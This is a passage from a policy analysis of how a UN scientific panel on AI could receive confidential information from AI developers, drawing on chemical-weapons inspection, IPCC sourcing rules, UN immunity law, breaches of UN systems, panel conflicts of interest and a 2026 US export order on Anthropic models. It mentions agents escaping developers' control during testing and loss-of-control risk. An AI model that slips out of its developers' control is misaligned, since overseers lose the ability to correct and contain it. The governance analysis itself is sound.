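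A state can also steal confidential information from the inspectors. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. More recently, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the months after October 2025, and stopped a malware campaign designed to break into its systems. A UN body that held developers' secrets would attract the same attackers, which is another reason to leave most of those secrets with the developers.

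The OPCW's best-known leak came from its own staff. In March 2019 its fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. In May an inspector's internal engineering assessment appeared online. The inspector thought someone had probably placed the gas cylinders by hand, which would cast doubt on an attack from the air. The OPCW hired outside investigators, who concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality.

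Critics, including a former head of the OPCW, saw the inspectors as whistleblowers whose evidence the organisation had suppressed. The OPCW replied that the inspectors had lacked access to much of the later evidence. In 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. The leak let opponents cite an official-looking document against a report whose full evidence the public could not see, though it did not overturn the finding.

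The OPCW's rules treat a leak by a dissenting expert as an ordinary breach, because they cover any unauthorised disclosure "regardless of the intention or the consequences". A UN body should let its experts record dissent in the published report, which would give them much less reason to leak.

The OPCW has detailed rules for dealing with breaches of confidentiality, but they do little to reassure companies. If a state alleges a breach, the director-general must investigate. Serving staff face discipline, and former staff can be censured in writing, barred from future employment or stripped of financial benefits. In serious cases, the director-general can waive immunity so that a national court can try the person responsible. A state that rejects the outcome can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission, which had 20 members when it first met, according to the OPCW's *Report of the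 First Meeting of the Commission for the Settlement* (1997).

A company cannot force the OPCW to investigate a leak, and the confidentiality annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. A chemical company has to accept these terms because its state signed the convention. An AI developer negotiating freely would probably reject them and demand arbitration.

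### Secret evidence in a public report

Confidential information is harder for the UN Panel to use than for inspectors, because the Panel writes public reports and readers of a scientific assessment expect to be able to check its claims. An inspector can tell member states that a plant is in order without showing them its records.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets its authors use unpublished sources if they assess the quality of each source and make it available to the report's reviewers. People can register as expert reviewers by declaring their own expertise, so in practice the availability requirement comes close to requiring publication. Under such a rule, a developer's confidential test results would qualify only if the developer agreed to show them to anyone who registered as a reviewer.

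The IPCC has good reason to want its sources visible. Its 2007 report stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Critics traced the date to a report by the campaign group WWF and from there to a magazine interview, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010. If the source had been confidential, the mistake might not have been corrected.

The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows how relying on confidential evidence can make a body's conclusions hard to check. In March 2015 the WHO's cancer agency, which uses only publicly available evidence, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. In November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer, relying partly on unpublished studies by manufacturers. The two bodies also asked somewhat different questions, and without access to the unpublished studies, outsiders could not tell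 how much those studies explained the disagreement. In 2019 an EU court ordered the authority to reconsider its refusal to release them, and the EU has since required routine publication of such studies.

UN agencies themselves use confidential company data. A joint expert meeting of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reviews pesticides, largely on the basis of unpublished studies that belong to the manufacturers. It publishes summaries of the studies and its own conclusions. Companies submit the studies because many countries use the meeting's conclusions to set limits on pesticide residues in food, and a product without a limit is harder to sell. The UN can therefore get confidential research from companies without compelling them to share it, if they gain something they value in return.

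A public assessment can use evidence its readers cannot see, but they then have to trust the experts who saw it. I think the UN Panel could make this acceptable by publishing two levels of confidence, one based on public evidence alone and one that includes the confidential evidence. For example, it might report medium confidence from public sources that developers regularly lose control of agents during testing, and high confidence once it includes confidential incident files. Two reviewers from different countries who were not involved in the drafting should read the files and confirm that they support the change in confidence. The Panel should also not base any major conclusion on confidential evidence alone, and it should publish that evidence once it is no longer sensitive.

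### Proposals to inspect AI

Many people have suggested an "IAEA for AI", but few have explained how to build one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases:

1. AI safety institutes run the first evaluations of frontier models.
2. They develop their international network.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards.
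4. The agency starts to monitor whether states comply with them.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The first two phases have largely happened, the late-2026 appeals from Norway, Finland and Barbados belong to the third, and nobody has started the fourth.

Belfield's plan also addresses the lack of leverage through a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of AI. Belfield points out that this supply chain is unusually concentrated, with many steps depending on one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The threat of losing access to chips would work well against a state that has to import them, but poorly against the United States, which controls much of the supply and is home to most of the developers.

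The plan assumes that progress in AI will continue to require ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. Several existing models exceed the ban's threshold, which is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

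The treaty would work mainly by controlling chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. To find hidden chips, states would combine sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant devices could take over some of the monitoring.

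Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also give intelligence agencies a large role and support separate checks by the United States and China, which is realistic because neither country would rely on the UN alone for something so important. But while UNSCOM's intelligence links were at least partly hidden, under this treaty the two main rivals would openly inspect each other's data centres, and each would have to assume that the other was collecting commercial and military secrets.

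The draft would make it hard to train a stronger model in secret, which would help answer one part of the capability question. It was not designed to count incidents or measure how people in Kenya use a chatbot, and chip records would not provide that information.

### Where the analogies hold and fail

Private chemical plants have accepted international inspection since 1997, which shows that inspection can extend to companies. This answers a common objection to using nuclear inspection as a model for AI, that states own nuclear material while companies own AI. The small number of AI developers would also make inspection easier. Belfield expects an international regime to focus on five to ten of the largest companies, so an agency with the OPCW's capacity of 200 inspections a year could visit each of ten developers 20 times a year.

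The comparison between chemical plants and AI developers is weaker when it comes to technical knowledge. A government chemist can understand what a chemical plant does, but most governments know much less about frontier models than the companies that build them. A national authority might therefore pass on a developer's declaration without being able to judge it.

The OPCW guards against the theft of process diagrams by leaving them at the plant. The same approach would work for model weights, which can also be copied, but a mistake would be more serious. Someone who steals a diagram still has to build a factory, while someone who steals the weights needs only enough computers to run the model.

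Copying also makes it easier to hide the evidence. The rules on challenge inspections provide for watching the gates, on the assumption that a cheating state would need lorries to remove evidence, but a developer could delete a model or send it abroad over a network. Nuclear inspectors can also find traces of uranium on surfaces years later, while a securely deleted model may leave no trace. An AI inspectorate would therefore need tamper-evident records that the developer created before the inspection, such as the nightly hashes of agents' logs.

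Delay is a greater problem. If developers reported on the British schedule for chemicals, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have appeared in a declaration until the end of March 2027. Even a challenge inspection could take five days from first notice to entry. Yearly declarations would still be useful for counting incidents, but a monitoring body that wanted to warn governments would need reports within days, as the EU's code and New York's law require.

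There is also no agreed list of dangerous AI abilities to test for. Chemical inspectors compare samples with a list of banned or controlled substances that rarely changes. Dangerous abilities in AI are harder to define, and a threshold could be out of date before states finished negotiating it. The agency would need the power to revise its tests without every member state ratifying the changes.

None of these bodies collects data on millions of members of the public, so none offers a real precedent for the usage question. The bank data hub comes closest, since a national authority collects sensitive data and passes on only what the hub needs. But that data is about banks, which have no right to privacy comparable to that of a person discussing an illness with a chatbot.

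A UN body could adopt the OPCW's classification levels, secrecy agreements and breach procedures without a treaty, because these rules govern its own conduct. But it could not give itself the right to demand declarations from AI developers or enter their buildings. OPCW inspectors have those rights because states negotiated for more than a decade and then passed laws to bind their own companies. AI inspectors would need the same consent from the countries where the developers are based.

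## Obstacles within the UN and from member states

Developers and their governments would have to trust the UN even if it never inspected anyone and only received counts and test results. The case against trusting it has four premises:

1. What the UN learns reaches its member states.
2. Some of those states would use it to compete with the developer or attack it.
3. The UN cannot secure its computers.
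4. A developer cannot sue the UN or its experts over a leak.

If all four are true, a developer should not give the UN any information that would seriously harm the developer if it got out. How far each is true depends on which files the UN holds and who can read them.

### How secrets reach governments

Governments have no formal right to see the UN Panel's papers. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, and all member states get its assessments at the same time. UN regulations from 2002 also forbid outside experts from passing unpublished information to a government without permission.

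The UN has kept secrets better when officials held them than when committees of states did. In 2005 a UN commission on atrocities in Darfur sealed a list of 51 suspects and gave it to the Secretary-General, who passed it to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The list did not become public. A year later, other UN experts named 17 people in a confidential annex for a Security Council committee, and journalists soon published names from it.

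UN officials have also passed information to governments. The UN human rights office acknowledged in 2017 that China and other countries regularly asked whether particular activists would attend its meetings, and that it sometimes confirmed that they would. The office said it did so only once accreditation was under way and it saw no obvious security risk. An employee who objected that this endangered the activists' families later lost her job.

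The Panel's own working methods are a more immediate problem. According to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that every member could read every working group's drafts and attend its meetings. This helps 40 people write one report, but the OPCW lets its staff see only what their work requires. If a developer gave a test result to the Panel's working group on security, Panel members who work for its rivals could read it.

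Ressa told the same meeting that the Panel had confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could see its documents. She presented these as protection against outside interference and did not mention limits on members' access to company secrets.

### States that spy on the UN

The United States and China have both spied on the UN, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Der Spiegel reported in 2013 that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences the previous summer. The agency had also once caught Chinese spies eavesdropping on the UN.

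The harm from espionage against the UN body would depend on what information was stolen. A Chinese intelligence service would gain little from learning that Anthropic had four incidents last year, but a great deal from learning which attacks an unreleased model can carry out. It could also try to steal that information from the developer, but the UN would be the easier target if its defences were weaker.

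### Breaches of UN computer systems

The UN's cybersecurity has often been weak. In July 2019 hackers broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna through a flaw in Microsoft software for which a fix had been available for months. They are thought to have taken about 400 gigabytes of data. The UN told staff to change their passwords without saying why, and the public learned of the breach only when the news organisation The New Humanitarian reported it in January 2020. Under the GDPR, a European company would normally have had to report such a breach to a regulator within 72 hours.

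In 2021 hackers used a stolen login to enter the UN's network and stayed active there for at least four months, according to Resecurity, the security firm that discovered them. Criminals had been selling UN logins for as little as $1,000. More recently, hackers stole staff and procurement data from the UN Development Programme in 2024 and about 42,000 recruitment records from the UN's civil aviation agency.

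The closest precedent for a breach of the AI Panel is from 2017, when hackers broke into the computer of an expert on the UN panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea. They used a message so well tailored that the panel concluded they knew its investigations and working methods in detail. The AI Panel's members also work from many countries and meet mostly online, so one member's carelessness could compromise the whole panel's security.

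A developer that shares a file with the UN adds a second place from which someone can steal it, however good the developer's own security is. Developers have had breaches too. In 2023 a hacker read an internal discussion forum at OpenAI, and the company did not tell the public.

### What the 1946 Convention protects

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, a treaty from 1946, limits what national courts can do about a leak. More than 160 states have joined it, including the United States and China. Four of its sections matter here:

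- Section 2 makes the UN immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity. Even then, a court cannot seize its property.
- Section 4 makes the UN's archives inviolable, along with any document it owns or holds, wherever the document is.
- Section 22 covers "experts on mission", people outside the staff who carry out a task for the UN. Their papers are inviolable, and nobody can take them to court over what they say, write or do in the course of that task.
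- Section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract disputes and other private-law claims.

The Panel's members are probably experts on mission. In 1989 the International Court of Justice interpreted that term broadly to cover anyone outside the UN staff to whom the UN entrusts a mission. It also found that experts have this protection against their own governments, unless the government has made a reservation to the treaty.

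The UN's legal immunity helps a developer that worries about lawsuits, because no judge could make the UN hand over its copy of an incident file. But a court could still order the developer to produce the original, just as an American judge made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations.

The same immunity prevents the developer from suing the UN or its experts if they leak the file. Companies have sued a UN expert before, though for defamation rather than a leak. In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who monitored the independence of judges for the UN, criticised the handling of some commercial cases in a magazine interview. Companies and others sued him for about $112 million. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that he was immune, and said that claims against the UN over its experts' conduct should go through the procedure in Section 29.

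That procedure works best for claims under a contract with an arbitration clause, and other claimants may get nothing. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and nearly 10,000 people died. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the victims' claims, arguing that this would involve reviewing political and policy matters, and American courts upheld its immunity.

Even a developer that wins an arbitration will depend on the UN to pay, and the UN's regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion. States could set up an insured compensation fund, with a limit on each claim. The developer may also have recourse against an expert who deliberately sells a secret, because the Secretary-General has a duty to waive an expert's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. However, the Secretary-General also decides whether those conditions apply.

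### Panel members who work for developers

Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Among the other members, Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute.

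When the Panel assessed the break-in at Hugging Face, its members included employees of two of OpenAI's rivals and of Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI. There is no evidence that this distorted the brief, but it makes these members' remarks hard to interpret. On the day the brief came out, Barral, a Google executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa and Bengio, who do not work for a developer, also called for a calmer debate at the same event, so Barral was not necessarily protecting the industry.

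The UN requires Panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could cause a conflict. In June the EU asked for safeguards to keep members' employers out of the Panel's deliberations, and Ressa replied that members have to keep their disclosures up to date. The public can't check these disclosures. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found no published declarations of individual members' interests.

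Tucker and colleagues compare how three other bodies handle experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. They want the UN Panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a committee with rules on when members must recuse themselves.

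For confidential files, recusing reviewers with conflicts of interest matters more than publishing those conflicts, since disclosing that a reviewer works for a rival does not stop them from reading the files. The European Medicines Agency is stricter and does not use current employees of drug companies as experts.

### What such a member may disclose

A Panel member who works for a developer owes confidentiality to both the UN and the employer. The member must not tell the employer what the Panel has learned in confidence from a rival, or share the employer's secrets with the Panel without permission.

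Suppose the Panel is about to write that no developer has a model above a certain danger threshold, and a member knows that their employer has one. The member can't correct the mistake. Bengio said that each member can refuse to approve the report at the end of drafting and have the disagreement recorded. But if the member objected to that one sentence without explanation, colleagues would guess why.

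The member should therefore stay out of all discussions of unreleased models from the start, whatever they know. Their absence would then reveal nothing.

### Donors and the UN's response

The Panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation started by eBay's founder. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel has not published the amounts or any conditions.

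On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel's brief on OpenAI, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Some such links have long been public. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, named the investor Jaan Tallinn among its first donors in 2025, and Tallinn had earlier led an investment round in Anthropic.

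Such a tie does not give a donor access to files, and the brief was critical of OpenAI. The main problem is that a developer can cite the tie as a reason to refuse the Panel's requests. Tucker and colleagues recommend a pooled fund, so that nobody can connect one donor's money with a particular report.

### American opposition and Chinese support

In August 2025 the United States let the General Assembly establish the Panel by consensus. Six months later it insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".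 The United States did not speak at the June briefing.

American opposition does not make it illegal for OpenAI or Anthropic to answer the Panel. But developers want government contracts and good relations with regulators, so they would probably consult Washington before sharing anything sensitive.

Ukraine objected to the appointment of Neznamov, a manager at Sberbank, because the bank belongs to the Russian state. The United States put Sberbank under full blocking sanctions in 2022, so an American developer's lawyers would be wary of sending files to a group that includes him.

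China voted for the Panel's members, according to Euronews (2026). In June its representative said that the world did not want an "AI Iron curtain" and asked the Panel to encourage countries to share AI knowledge and open-source technology. The representative did not mention Chinese developers opening their records. China's support has therefore required little of it so far, and it would mean more if a Chinese developer reported its unpublished incidents. American developers could reasonably object to revealing theirs if no Chinese company did the same.

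### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, according to *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut down both models for everyone.

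Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain it.

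The department normally uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. In three earlier published opinions, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law because the user never receives the code.

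The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the export rules treat the mere possibility of extracting technology differently from handing it over. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. A week later, the department withdrew the order but reserved the right to require a licence again, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

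If a UN team had been testing Mythos 5 on 12 June, most of its members would have had to stop that evening, even if they were working in Anthropic's offices. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents could have continued, but other governments would have had less reason to trust results from them alone.

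On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain organisations "and their foreign national employees" from the licence for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Even if the UN had been one of these organisations, this wording might not have covered the Panel. Its members are unpaid outside experts, according to Citizen Portal.

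The risk of violating export controls depends on the kind of access. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to model weights is probably a release of technology, so white-box testing is more exposed to these controls than chatting with a model. Sharing an incident count should be safe, because nobody can use it to build or run a model. An agent's log that contains working attack code is a harder case. Testing in a secure enclave might avoid the problem if the foreign evaluators saw only the score, though a UN body should ask the department to confirm this first.

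The order also came with almost no warning. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. A UN body that has planned a three-month test could suddenly lose access, so it needs a standing licence that names its experts as well as its staff.

### The non-military limit

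At the June briefing, Russia insisted that the Panel's work should concern "purely" non-military uses of AI. Bengio agreed that the Panel had to leave out military applications, but said it could cover cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists.

Hacking has both military and non-military uses, and the Commerce Department treated the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models as military intelligence. A government could therefore classify a test result and tell the Panel that it is a military matter. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security, which brings the Panel's work even closer to military matters.

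The General Assembly could change the limit when it reviews the Panel's terms, but states with secret military AI programmes would have little reason to agree. For now, the Panel could define its danger thresholds in terms of harm to civilian networks. That would give it a good argument for requesting information, but it still could not overrule a government that classified that information.

### Money and secure rooms

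When Guterres presented the Panel's members in February, a journalist asked how the UN could support them when it expected to run out of money in July. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funding and that states were obliged to pay their dues (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Four months later, after a productive in-person meeting in Madrid in April, Bengio asked the Assembly to keep funding such meetings.

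In-person meetings matter for security because members can read a sensitive file together in a guarded room and leave it there. The Panel has no such room of its own. Its secretariat also combines staff from three UN bodies (the technology envoy's office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO), so a file sent to the secretariat could end up on three computer systems. Reading files at the developers' offices would be cheaper, since the UN would mainly pay for travel and a few cleared staff.

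### What would remove each obstacle

| Obstacle | What is needed | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| All members can see every working group's papers | A rule limiting access to those who need it | The Panel's bureau |
| Weak computer security | Money for separate systems and outside security tests | Member states and donors |
| Spying by states | No complete remedy; the UN can leave the most valuable files with developers | The UN and developers |
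| No right to sue | A rule in each contract providing for arbitration, and money for compensation | The UN and member states |
| Members who work for developers | A rule on recusal and published declarations | The Panel's bureau |
| Donors with ties to developers | A rule on disclosure, and pooled money | The UN and donors |
| American opposition | A political decision | The US government |
| No Chinese company data | A political decision | The Chinese government |
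| Export controls | A political decision to grant a standing licence | The US government |
| The non-military limit | A political decision to change the mandate | The General Assembly |
| No secure rooms or cleared staff | Money | Member states and donors |

The Panel's bureau could adopt the rules on access and recusal within weeks. The political decisions will take longer, but the UN should improve security without waiting for them. An American official deciding on a standing licence would find it much easier to approve one for a body that had already passed an independent security test.
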